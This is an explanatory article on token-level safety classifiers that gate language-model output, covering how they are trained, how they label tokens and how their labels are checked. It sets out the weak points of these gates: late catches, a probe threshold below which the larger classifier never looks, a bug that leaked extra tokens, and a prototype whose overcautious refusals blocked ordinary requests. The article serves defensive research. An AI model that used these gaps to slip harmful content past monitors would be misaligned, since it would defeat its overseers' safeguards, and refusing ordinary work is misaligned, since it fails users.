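# Does a principle-compliance classifier reduce harmful outputs? Label checks, token-level tests and missed harm

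## A classifier that scores each token, and the claim made for it

A principle-compliance classifier is a machine-learning model that runs beside a large language model and estimates whether a text complies with a written list of principles. Developers add one because people find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get a language model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and the classifier scores each token as it appears. When the score gets high enough, the system acts, usually by cutting off the response.

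Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the fullest account of such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Both systems are meant to reduce harm in the world as well as harmful text. Sharma and colleagues aim to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of queries in a domain. They believe this would significantly reduce the real-world risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons once that risk becomes substantial. Many other things must also go right for token scores to keep someone from building a weapon.

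### The constitution

The written list of principles, called a constitution, sets out in ordinary language which content is permitted and which is restricted. In the chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues print, the restricted part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and evading export controls and supplier checks. The permitted part is much longer. It includes household chemicals, school laboratory work, batteries, cooking and the colours of fireworks, to stop the classifier from treating chemistry itself as a warning sign.

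The permitted part also lists some harmful activities, such as creating a phishing scam or counterfeiting money. It counts them as harmless with respect to chemical weapons. A classifier's error rates are relative to the constitution it follows, so letting a phishing email through is not an error under this one.

Other constitutions try to cover everything. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents an open guard whose constitution has 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. In both cases, language models write example texts to fit the categories, and the classifier learns from these examples instead of having the principles programmed into it.

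### From prefix to score, from score to decision

The 2025 system had two classifiers. An input classifier read the user's prompt and could block it before the model answered. This check is imprecise on its own. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a guard that works from the prompt has to reject every prompt that could produce harm from any model. So an output classifier also read the response as the model generated it.

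The output classifier is a language model with a small extra component that turns its internal state at each token into a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, given only the tokens so far (the prefix). It is written p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′), where y = 1 means that the full sequence is harmful and T′ is the number of tokens in the prefix. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system blocks the output and stops streaming.

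Other guards define the score differently. In HaloGuard 2.0, it is the probability that the response *so far* is unsafe. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A high score at that point may be a fair forecast of the rest of the response, but it is wrong as a description of the text so far.

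Lowering the threshold makes the gate (the rule that turns scores into action) catch more harmful text but also interrupt more harmless text. The prototype that Anthropic first gave to outside testers favoured robustness so heavily, in its design and its thresholds, that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A later version, with a longer permitted list, recalibrated thresholds and other changes, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. To choose that version's input and output thresholds, Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms in advance, but not on misses, and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was a rise of at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

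A gate can wait for more than one token to cross a threshold before it acts. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a "delay-k" rule that stops generation once the monitor has counted k harmful tokens. HaloGuard 2.0 fires when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues chose this pair of conditions because a single threshold reacts to isolated spikes, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores cannot fire on a three-word harmful answer.

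### The 2026 version

A response that looks innocent on its own can look harmful when read with its prompt. The HaloGuard paper gives the example "Sure, here is the recipe." Further testing of the 2025 system found attacks that exploited this, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It assesses the prompt first and then, as the response arrives, evaluates each batch of new tokens together with the prompt.

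This took about 50% more computation than the older pair, and the rest of the redesign aimed to reduce that. It uses a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses activations, the large arrays of internal numbers that Claude already computes at every token as it generates text. The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability, σ(Wᵀψₜ + b), where ψₜ is the activations at token t. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model of 27 billion parameters, the probe needs some 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for passing the same token through a small separate model. A running average smooths the scores so that one odd token does not set off the gate.

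In the production design, the probe scores every exchange. If its score crosses a first threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, of the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, compares this to passing a doubtful request up to a manager. The first threshold can be low because crossing it does not cause a refusal. Anthropic ran the system for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, recording scores on real traffic without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one flag for every 110 escalations. The design's weakness is that the larger classifier never scores an exchange if the probe's score stays below the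 first threshold throughout.

### What a gate can do on a flag

Stopping the response is the simplest action. *FreoStream* (2026) formally defines a guard that labels each token safe or unsafe and then either continues or blocks. HaloGuard 2.0 supplies only the signal, and the application that runs it determines whether to stop the response, substitute a safe ending, or let it finish and send it to review. *PGuard* (2026), a guard from Alibaba that works from the model's own activations, also lets the operator choose between reporting, interrupting and steering.

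Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. Researchers compute a direction v, the average difference between activations on desired and undesired text, and add it to the model's current state h, so that h becomes h + α·g(h)·v. The number α sets the strength and g(h) is the gate. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) explain in *GAPS* that the CAST method sets g to 0 or 1, while DSAS lets it take any value in between, depending on how strongly a probe detects the unwanted behaviour. Their own method also selects which individual neurons to push. The gate matters because constant steering makes the text less fluent. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) attribute this to pushing the model, token after token, away from the states it was trained on. One of their gates uses only the current token. The other also keeps a running record of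 recent tokens, so that it steers more in response to a steady drift than to a brief change. These gates take their direction from example texts, such as toxic ones, and not from a written constitution.

Resampling throws away the latest tokens and generates new ones. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that holds the most recent tokens in a buffer the user cannot see. When a guard model flags the text, the system empties the buffer, returns the language model to its earlier state and tries again, up to a set number of times. The main experiment used a buffer of 40 tokens and at most five attempts. Buffering makes the user wait before the first word appears.

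Escalation sends the case to a slower, more careful check, such as a larger classifier or a person, or to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a developer's request on one of the newer Claude models, the developer can usually still get an answer by sending it to another model. This reduces the effect of a false alarm but doesn't prevent it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that in June 2026 a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to a lesser model.

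A stopped response is the opening of the response the model would have produced anyway, so it cannot do more harm than the full response, except in odd cases such as when a safety warning is cut off. Steering, resampling and switching models produce new text, which anyone measuring harm has to judge afresh. Mistakes from these actions are also easier to overlook, because people notice an answer that breaks off in mid-sentence but may well not notice one that steering has made slightly worse.

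### Misses, false positives and late catches

The onset is the first token at which a response becomes harmful. We can use it to define the three errors at each of three levels.

| Level | Miss | False positive | Late catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A harmful token scores below the threshold | A harmless token scores above it | The first crossing comes some tokens after the onset |
| Response | The gate never acts on a harmful response | The gate acts on a harmless response | The gate acts after the reader has seen harmful content |
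| Conversation | Harmful content gets through, in one exchange or spread over several, and the gate never acts | The gate acts although the conversation as a whole is harmless | The gate acts in a later exchange, after an earlier one has delivered the content |

Results at one level do not carry over to the next. In an invented example, the constitution forbids giving away the passphrase to a building's alarm, and the model answers: "Happy to help. The passphrase is amber falcon river stone, so type it on the pad and walk in." If each word counts as one token, the answer has nineteen tokens. The onset is the seventh ("amber"), and the thirteen tokens from there to the end are labeled harmful. The gate stops the stream at the first token whose score crosses the threshold and withholds that token.

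Suppose classifier A, run over the finished text, scores above the threshold only on "amber". It catches one of the thirteen harmful tokens, or 8%, but in live use the reader sees only "Happy to help. The passphrase is". Classifier B crosses the threshold at "so" and stays above it to the end. It catches nine of the thirteen, or 69%, but in live use the reader has already seen the whole passphrase.

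Whether a classifier stops harmful output in time depends as much on the stopping rule as on the scores. Under a delay-k rule with k = 3, classifier A would never trigger a stop, so it would miss the harm it otherwise catches perfectly. If the gate held back the latest 40 tokens, as CARE does, classifier B would stop the output in time.

Statistics can leave out harmful text that users see before a classifier blocks the response. Sharma and colleagues looked for such text in 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. For each response that the output classifier had blocked, they kept only the text up to the token where the score crossed the threshold, and had a language model assess it. The model judged 117 of these partial responses harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. In tests on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the classifier flagged the exchange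 at any point, so a classifier like B would have no recorded failures. They note that this method may understate the attackers' success.

Whole conversations need their own check, since each answer may pass while the series adds up to something restricted. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each response, Claude writes a short assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human review. The check does not block anything (Business Today, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*), so the user has already received any restricted material it finds.

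### The chain of links

The claim that a gate reduces harm rests on five links, and a break in any one of them is enough to defeat it.

1. Principle to label. A person or a model has to turn a sentence of the constitution into a verdict on thousands of particular texts, and the verdicts have to match what the sentence was meant to cover.
2. Label to token score. The classifier has to learn the harmful content itself and not something that merely tends to accompany it. The first training phase of HaloGuard 2.0 produced a guard that largely judged the prompt and ignored the answer.
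3. Score to intervention. A high score has to lead to action, and soon enough. During Anthropic's 2025 testing an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 further tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. The classifier had done its part.
4. Intervention to less harmful output. What people obtain with the gate running has to be less harmful than what they would have obtained without it, counting any text that replaces the original and anything they get by rewording the request and trying again.
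5. Less harmful output to less harm in the world. The withheld text has to be something that a person needed, could not easily find elsewhere and would have acted on. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable and detailed answers at nearly every step of a long technical process, so that even a leaky gate could spoil the attempt. They support this with a simplified model of such a process, which they themselves call illustrative.

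## How each token gets its training label

A gate needs a classification at every token, but the people and models who label training data nearly always label whole responses. Developers have to convert these response labels into token labels, and their method determines what the classifier will treat as the start of harm.

Researchers could train a classifier on complete responses, without labeling each token, and then run it on each growing fragment, but this can cause many more false alarms. *From Judgment to Interference*, the paper behind the delay-k rule, reports results for such a classifier, built on the open language model Qwen2.5-7B. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses when it read them whole and 37% when it read them token by token, even though the researchers had tuned the stopping rule for it. Fragments were unlike anything in its training data, and a 200-token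 response also gives a classifier 200 chances to raise a false alarm.

In one example from that paper's data, a user's message asks the model to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email account, and suggest a healthy breakfast. The model does all four in that order. The response as a whole is harmful, but the sorted numbers, the poem and the omelette recipe are not. The training methods below would differ quite a lot in how they label these tokens.

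### Labels that come from how the text was made

Sharma and colleagues label each answer harmful or harmless according to which kind they asked a language model to write. They use a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained to be useful but not to refuse. It writes queries that cover the categories of the constitution, then both harmful and harmless answers to each query. The model still sometimes refuses, and labeling a refusal "harmful" would teach the classifier that refusals are harmful, so a second language model is prompted to filter them out.

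The researchers then multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the instructions around them and applying known jailbreak techniques. These changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so each copy keeps the label of its original. A translation that garbled a procedure until it was useless would still be labelled harmful. The researchers also use a language model to generate new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless text to help reduce false alarms.

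This process yields one label, y, for each complete response. To train the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues apply that label to every prefix. The classifier's training minimises this loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are:

L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T

T is the length of the response, so the sum has one term for each prefix. L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It is about 0.02 if that probability was 98% and about 4 if it was 2%. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It limits overfitting, and λ sets its strength.

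This loss labels every token of a harmful response as harmful, starting with the first. The sorted numbers get the same label as the instructions for breaking into the account. That label makes sense if the score is meant to forecast the whole response. The loss is lowest when the score on an opening equals the share of training responses with that opening that turned out harmful. But this share depends on the training mix, where harmful answers are common. They are rare in live traffic, so the same opening should get a much lower score there.

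The loss also ignores the fact that a gate cannot take back a decision to stop, however harmless the rest of the response would have been. Sharma and colleagues therefore tried replacing the score at each token with the highest score so far, the cumulative maximum:

p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′) = max σ(z_s), taken over all s ≤ T′

Here z_s is the raw score at token s, and σ converts it to a probability. With this change, one high score early in a harmless response counts as an error at every later token too, just as one false alarm costs a real user the whole remainder. This improved the classifier's performance. But it also meant that only the highest-scoring token passed on any correction to the classifier, which can make training unstable. The researchers' solution was to blend the two versions:

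(1 − ω) · σ(z_T′) + ω · max σ(z_s)

The weight ω starts at 0, which gives the plain score, and rises steadily until it reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

The cumulative maximum does not stop the loss from penalizing low scores on a harmless opening when the response later turns harmful. If no token in the opening scores high, the maximum there is also low.

### Two responses with the same opening

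Cunningham and colleagues tackled that problem when they trained the linear probe for the 2026 system. Their labels cover even more text than before, because y = 1 means that the whole exchange (prompt and response together) contains something that calls for a refusal.

For the probe, they replaced the yes-or-no labels with soft labels, which are scores from a larger classifier they had built from Claude Sonnet 4. A borderline exchange can get an intermediate score, but the probe performed about as well with either kind of label. A soft label is still a single number for the whole exchange, so it doesn't show where the harm begins.

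The probe's improvement came from the loss. Suppose that responses A and B open with the same 20 harmless tokens. A continues with 20 harmful tokens and B with 20 harmless ones, so A's label is 1 and B's is 0. During the opening the classifier has identical text in front of it and must give both responses the same probability of harm, p. The combined cross-entropy at each of those tokens is

−log p − log(1 − p)

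which is smallest at p = 0.5. Any higher value would help with A but cost more on B, and any lower value would do the reverse. Plain cross-entropy therefore trains the classifier to give a score of 0.5 to text that is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They smoothed the scores during training as well as in live use, by averaging the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens. Much shorter and much longer windows did worse. They also stopped treating all tokens equally:

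L = Σ w_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_t′/τ)

In this formula, z̄_t is the averaged raw score at token t. The weights w_t add up to 1 and grow exponentially with the score, so the loss depends mostly on the highest-scoring tokens. Raising the temperature τ reduces this concentration, and a very large τ makes the weights nearly equal. The researchers used τ = 1.

The following example uses invented scores and ignores the averaging. Suppose the classifier gives every harmless token a raw score of −4 (a probability of 1.8%) and every harmful token +4 (98.2%), as a gate requires. Each of the 20 opening tokens in response A then has a cross-entropy of about 4, because it is labeled harmful but has a low score. With equal weights, A's average loss is about 2.0, and training would push the opening scores up. With the new weights, an opening token counts about one three-thousandth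 as much as a harmful one, and A's loss is 0.019, so the classifier can treat the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss.

For false alarms, the weights instead increase the loss. If one of the 40 tokens in response B wrongly scores +4, the equal-weight average loss is 0.12, but the weighted loss is 3.97.

However, this loss barely penalizes a late alarm. If the classifier scores −4 on the first 15 harmful tokens of response A and +4 only on the last five, the weighted loss rises from 0.019 to just 0.028. Sharma and colleagues' loss pushes the classifier to fire too early, on text that is still harmless. The newer loss removes that pressure but lets the classifier fire at any point after the harm begins.

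Cunningham and colleagues found that the averaging and the weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and that the two together lowered it most. The combination also beat both the pure and blended versions of the cumulative maximum. They ran these comparisons on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Because a flag anywhere in an exchange counted as a successful defence, the tests could not show whether the better loss produced later alarms.

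It is also unclear how much special training for fragments a large classifier needs. For their first exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues reused their input classifier without any training specific to exchanges, and it resisted attacks better than the older pair of classifiers. The Qwen2.5 classifier, by contrast, had 37% false alarms. One difference is that Cunningham and colleagues first set the threshold so that the system refused only 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

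### Sampling what could come next

*Qwen3Guard* is a family of open guards from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its streaming version learns from labels that mark where unsafe or controversial content starts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team begins with complete responses labelled safe, unsafe or controversial. People labelled some of the data, and the rest got their labels from a vote among several Qwen models. "Controversial" covers cases on which a strict and a lenient version of the guard disagree. The team then goes through each unsafe or controversial response one token at a time to find where the problem starts.

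1. They cut the response after token i and keep the prefix.
2. Several different language models each write continuations of that prefix.
3. A sibling guard that judges finished texts reads each completed response. If it finds at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix goes on to the next step.
4. A much larger Qwen model judges the prefix alone, under instructions not to guess what comes next.
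5. The first token at which both checks find harm becomes the boundary. That token and all later ones take the label of the full response, and all earlier ones count as safe.

The percentage in step 3 estimates the probability that text with this opening will end up harmful. Sharma and colleagues' classifier estimates the same kind of probability, but learns it from the mix of responses in its training data. The Qwen team measures it separately for each prefix by generating continuations. They chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments.

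Step 4 is needed because a high percentage may reflect the models that write the continuations more than the prefix. Some language models produce harmful text from almost any starting point, so without this check the boundary could land on a harmless phrase. The final rule therefore requires that harm is very likely to follow and that the prefix already contains some. For the response with four tasks, this should put the boundary somewhere in the answer about the email account. The numbers and the poem now count as safe, but the omelette recipe still counts as unsafe because it comes after the boundary.

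Labelling the recipe unsafe does little damage if the gate stops at the first flag, since no user would reach it. The Qwen team's dependence on its own models is more worrying. Qwen models vote on the response labels, judge the continuations and confirm the boundary. If they all miss some type of harm, a response containing it may get a boundary that is too late or never enter the unsafe set. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a response of 300 tokens, ten continuations per prefix would mean 3,000 generated texts.

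### Labelling words by part of speech

An approach that takes fewer resources is to decide which words inside a harmful response are the harmful ones. *From Judgment to Interference* uses this approach for its guard, the Streaming Content Monitor. Its data combines responses from an existing dataset, WildGuard, with new ones from a model without safety training. Three moderation tools voted on whether each new response was harmful. The paper then tries three ways of finding the harmful words.

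The researchers tried three ways of labeling tokens. First, they compared two versions of the same language model, with and without safety training, and marked every token whose probability differed between them by a large margin (0.5). Second, they asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless only by deleting words, and marked whatever it deleted. They checked the results by hand and found neither set of labels reasonable enough. They based the third method on their observation that nouns, verbs and adjectives convey harmful intent more than prepositions and conjunctions do.

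A language model splits each response into sentences and labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers keep a harmful response only if it has at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it has none. A standard grammar tool then identifies the parts of speech in each harmful sentence. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in these sentences get a harmful label, and all other tokens get a harmless one.

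To compare the methods, the researchers trained the same small guard on each set of labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of cases that the guard caught, and averaged it over harmful and harmless responses. The labels from comparing two models scored 89.9 out of 100, the deletion labels 92.8 and the part-of-speech labels 97.9. These scores are for verdicts on whole responses. They show that the guard trained on part-of-speech labels flags the right responses, but a guard could get the same score by flagging the wrong words.

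Filtering the data may also have made the task easier. The collection shrank from about 43,600 responses to 29,000 in the final dataset, and the number of harmless responses fell from 29,564 to 16,245. If the sentence check caused most of that loss, it removed the harmless responses in which a language model had found something suspicious. Those responses are the most likely to cause false alarms, and the test set would contain fewer of them because it comes from the filtered data.

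This is the only method here that lets the harmful label stop and start again within a response. In the response with four tasks, words in the email answer are labeled harmful and the omelette recipe is labeled harmless. Across harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of sentences and 33% of words carry the harmful label. Labels also change within a sentence, because a word such as "into" is always labeled harmless. A rule that requires several high scores in a row therefore fits these labels poorly. A delay-k rule fits them better because it counts harmful tokens wherever they appear. The researchers used k = 4 for all three sizes of their guard.

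To give the token scores some sense of the whole, the researchers trained a second scorer alongside the first. It reads the finished response, and they remove it before the guard goes into use. An extra term in the loss ties the two scorers together by pushing this quantity towards 1:

1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok

Here c_hol is the score for the complete response and c_tok is the highest score of any token. The quantity is low only when the response as a whole looks harmful and no single token does. Dropping the term lowered F1 by more than five points for the middle-sized guard, but by only about one point each for the smaller and larger ones.

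The term works in one direction only. When the complete response looks harmless, c_hol is close to 0 and the quantity is close to 1, however high the token scores are. The guard therefore has to learn from the token labels not to flag harmless text. This fits the researchers' finding that false alarms became frequent when they gave the token labels no weight in training.

Each token's label depends on a language model's verdict on its sentence and on the token's part of speech. The researchers acknowledge that parts of speech cannot capture everything that makes a text harmful.

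### Onsets fixed in advance

This guesswork is necessary because the text exists before anyone asks where its harm begins. Lenin and colleagues avoided it in part of their training data by choosing where the harm would begin and then generating text to fit. They work for the company that releases HaloGuard 2.0, and the results come from their own technical report.

The first set of training data showed why this might be needed. Of its 144,721 unsafe responses, only 3,122 (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. Models with weakened safety training wrote these responses, and such models tend to start answering straight away. The choice between labelling methods hardly matters in data like this, because when a response is harmful from its first token, labelling every prefix gives the same result as labelling from the onset.

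But a guard trained on such data can learn to rely little on the response. HaloGuard sees the prompt, which is usually enough to predict whether the first token will be harmful. As a result, the first phase of training produced a guard that mostly judged prompts. Sharma and colleagues also used a model without refusal training to write harmful answers, so their data may have a similar pattern. Their output classifier could not take the same shortcut because it never saw the prompt, but an exchange classifier, which sees both prompt and response, could.

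For a second set of 106,043 responses, Lenin and colleagues had models write the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately. The opening might restate the question, add a warning or refuse. The onset is where the harmful continuation starts. Of the unsafe responses, 51.2% have safe text before the onset. Each unsafe response is paired with a safe one that the same model wrote for the same prompt, and an independent judge checks both labels.

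The twins were a response to an earlier failure. Lenin and colleagues had relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false positive rate, but the share of harmful responses that the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard had learned that the topics themselves were safe.

Every token before the onset is labeled safe, and every token from the onset to the end is labeled unsafe, including any token that straddles the boundary. The loss excludes tokens in the prompt, in responses whose label is in dispute, and in unsafe responses that lost their harmful part when the text was cut to length. In a response that turns from safe to unsafe, tokens within 16 positions of the onset count five times as much as the others in the first phase and three times as much in the second. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues'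 loss, this loss directly penalizes the guard for firing late.

It is hard to tell how much the exact onsets helped. HaloGuard's average F1 on six public test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6 after the second phase, but that phase also introduced the twins and targeted the guard's known mistakes, and Lenin and colleagues then averaged the weights of the old and new models. In an earlier round, the second-phase model scored 69.1 before averaging, and a model trained from scratch on both sets of data scored 70.7, both worse than the original guard. Some of the known mistakes also came from the same six test sets, so the new training data targeted weaknesses that those tests had revealed, although Lenin and colleagues screened out copies and near-copies of the test items.

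Building a response from two pieces may also leave a visible join, such as a sudden change in tone or level of detail. A guard could learn to detect the join, particularly if safe responses rarely contain one. Some harmful responses also have no clear onset. When an answer drifts over several paragraphs from textbook chemistry into a usable procedure, careful readers could disagree about where it became harmful. Training data with a sharp boundary in every example does little to prepare the guard for such cases.

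## How labels are checked, for training and for grading outputs

A classifier learns the mistakes in its training labels, and mistakes in grading outputs distort any test of the finished classifier. Developers check both the labels and the grades by having several people label the same text, comparing machine labels with human ones, or auditing a random sample. Each of these checks misses some kinds of mistake.

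### Agreement between people

When two people label the same texts, the simplest measure is the share on which they agree. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who each called half of all texts harmful by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share we would expect them to agree on if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people each call half the texts harmful and agree on 90% of all the texts, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

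For more than two people, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula, but p_o is the share of pairs of people who agree on a text, averaged over all texts, and p_e comes from how common each label is overall. If three of four people give a text the same label, three of the six pairs agree, so the text contributes 0.5 to the average.

For the same rate of agreement, kappa is much lower when one label is rare. Suppose two people each call 5% of texts harmful. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, 95% agreement gives 0.9. A kappa from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how reliably people would label live traffic, where harm is rare. Kappa also doesn't reveal a misunderstanding that all the labellers share.

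Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked six university students to relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public training set for safety classifiers. The students saw only the prompts and rated each one on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, which the researchers then reduced to safe or harmful. Agreement between students, measured on the 225 prompts that more than one of them had labelled, was 0.55 (kappa). Relabelling changed the original label of 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

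The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts. They trained three small classifiers and kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. In an appendix, they instead describe the prompts as ones that a strong guard had misclassified. Under either description, 27.5% is not a rate for the whole dataset. If the appendix is right, the rate is further inflated, because a guard that disagrees with a label is sometimes correct and its "errors" would therefore include unusually many wrong labels.

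Even for these prompts, the error rate of the original labels was not necessarily 27.5%. If the two labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students disagreed with each other on roughly 22% of prompts, nearly as often as a student disagreed with the original labels. Agreement would probably have been lower on the full pool, because Ferrao and colleagues discarded 11.4% of the annotations. They did so mainly where a student had marked the prompt for removal, for instance as nonsensical or too ambiguous to label.

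There is some evidence that the new labels are better overall. The same model, trained in the same way on each set of labels, had an average F1 on held-out data of 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new ones. That is a small gain from changing more than a quarter of the labels, as we would expect if many of the changes were between two defensible readings. On prompts with two defensible readings, a classifier's error rate depends partly on who labelled them.

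### Checking machine labels in bulk

People are too slow to label most training sets, so they often label a small part and a language model labels the rest. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 56,931 sentences of written reasoning from models that had complied with harmful requests. Each sentence got one of 16 labels for its role, such as acknowledging a risk or breaking a harmful task into steps. Eight people, in two groups of four, labelled 691 sentences, and agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set for about $22, using some of the human labels as examples.

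To check the result, the researchers compared how common each label was in the human part and in the full machine-labelled set. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

This measure is 0 when the two label distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no label in common. The result was 0.035 bits, which Kakkar and colleagues took as a sign of strong consistency.

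Matching the overall share of each label does not show that individual labels are right. Suppose that 70 of 100 sentences are harmful, and a machine assigns 70 harmful labels and 30 harmless ones at random. The divergence is 0, but on average only 58 labels are correct and kappa is 0. The 16 labels also include pairs that are easy to confuse. "This activity is illegal" counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, and as a token disclaimer if the model goes on to help. If a machine confused the two equally often in both directions, the shares would not change.

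Other results from the same benchmark also leave it unclear how good the labels are. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested without special training, reached an F1 of 0.56, averaged over the 16 labels. A far smaller Llama model trained on the benchmark's labels reached 0.64. Gemini may be worse at the task, or the Llama model may have learned Claude's particular way of reading borderline sentences. Comparing Claude's labels with human labels, sentence by sentence, on text not used in writing the prompt or the definitions would help show which explanation is right.

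Another way to check labels is to have several models vote and to ask people to decide when no label wins a majority. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three models from different developers to rate responses as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The prompts mostly combined text and images. The training set uses the majority label for the 4,625 responses on which the vote was unanimous and the 4,950 on which it was two to one. Human experts labelled only the 287 responses on which all three models differed, about 3% of the total, and agreed with one another fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74).

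This directs expert time to items on which the models disagree, but no expert sees an item if all three models make the same mistake. The researchers also compared the vote with expert labels on 150 random items from their test set. The vote matched the expert label on 95.3% of them. It caught 91.8% of the harmful items, missing four of 49. With so few harmful items, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

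If three models each overlook 10% of harmful items and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote overlooks only 2.8%. For the vote to overlook 8% with independent mistakes, each model would have to overlook about 18%. So either the individual models were fairly weak or their mistakes overlapped. Xiang and colleagues found only moderate similarity in how the three models voted. But they measured it on 500 items where the vote had split two to one, which excludes every unanimous mistake.

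A random audit can find unanimous mistakes, because every label has the same chance of being checked. The number of wrong labels in a random sample follows a binomial distribution, which gives a range for the error rate in the whole dataset. If an auditor checks 1,000 labels and finds seven wrong, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 1.4%. If the auditor checks 300 and finds none wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

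Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, estimate that 0.74% of the labels in a dataset of 163,016 transcripts are wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.57% to 0.99%. The labels mark whether a model states something it has reason to believe is false, and the dataset is for training probes to detect deception. They audited a sample of the labels with another language model, Claude Fable 5, and treated its verdicts as correct, so the interval accounts for sampling error but not for the auditor's mistakes.

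In one part of that dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 summarised how-to articles and then rewrote the summaries to include errors, such as swapped steps or changed quantities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 confirmed that the errors were there. If all three Claude models make the same mistake about some household task, a "truthful" summary could contain that mistake, and the audit would pass the label.

### What wrong labels do to a test score

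Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts and 50 of the labels (5%) are wrong. A perfect classifier disagrees with those 50 labels and scores 95%. A classifier that reproduces all 50 mistakes scores 100%, although it is right about only 95% of the texts, so anyone choosing between the two by score would pick the worse one.

A classifier can reproduce labelling mistakes only if they follow a pattern. Slips by a tired annotator mostly don't. If a classifier's own mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, its measured accuracy is

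a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is its true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. With e at 5%, a true accuracy of 98% appears as 93.2%, and one of 90% appears as 86%. Every score drops, but the better classifier still comes out ahead.

Systematic mistakes are more serious. If many translations were garbled but kept their harmful label, a classifier trained on them would learn to block gibberish, and it would score well for doing so on a test set made the same way.

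Random labelling mistakes are also a problem if the gate has a very high threshold. With 5% of labels flipped at random, training would push the score of even the most clearly harmful text towards 0.95. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would never reach 0.975, the score at which HaloGuard 2.0 acts on a single token.

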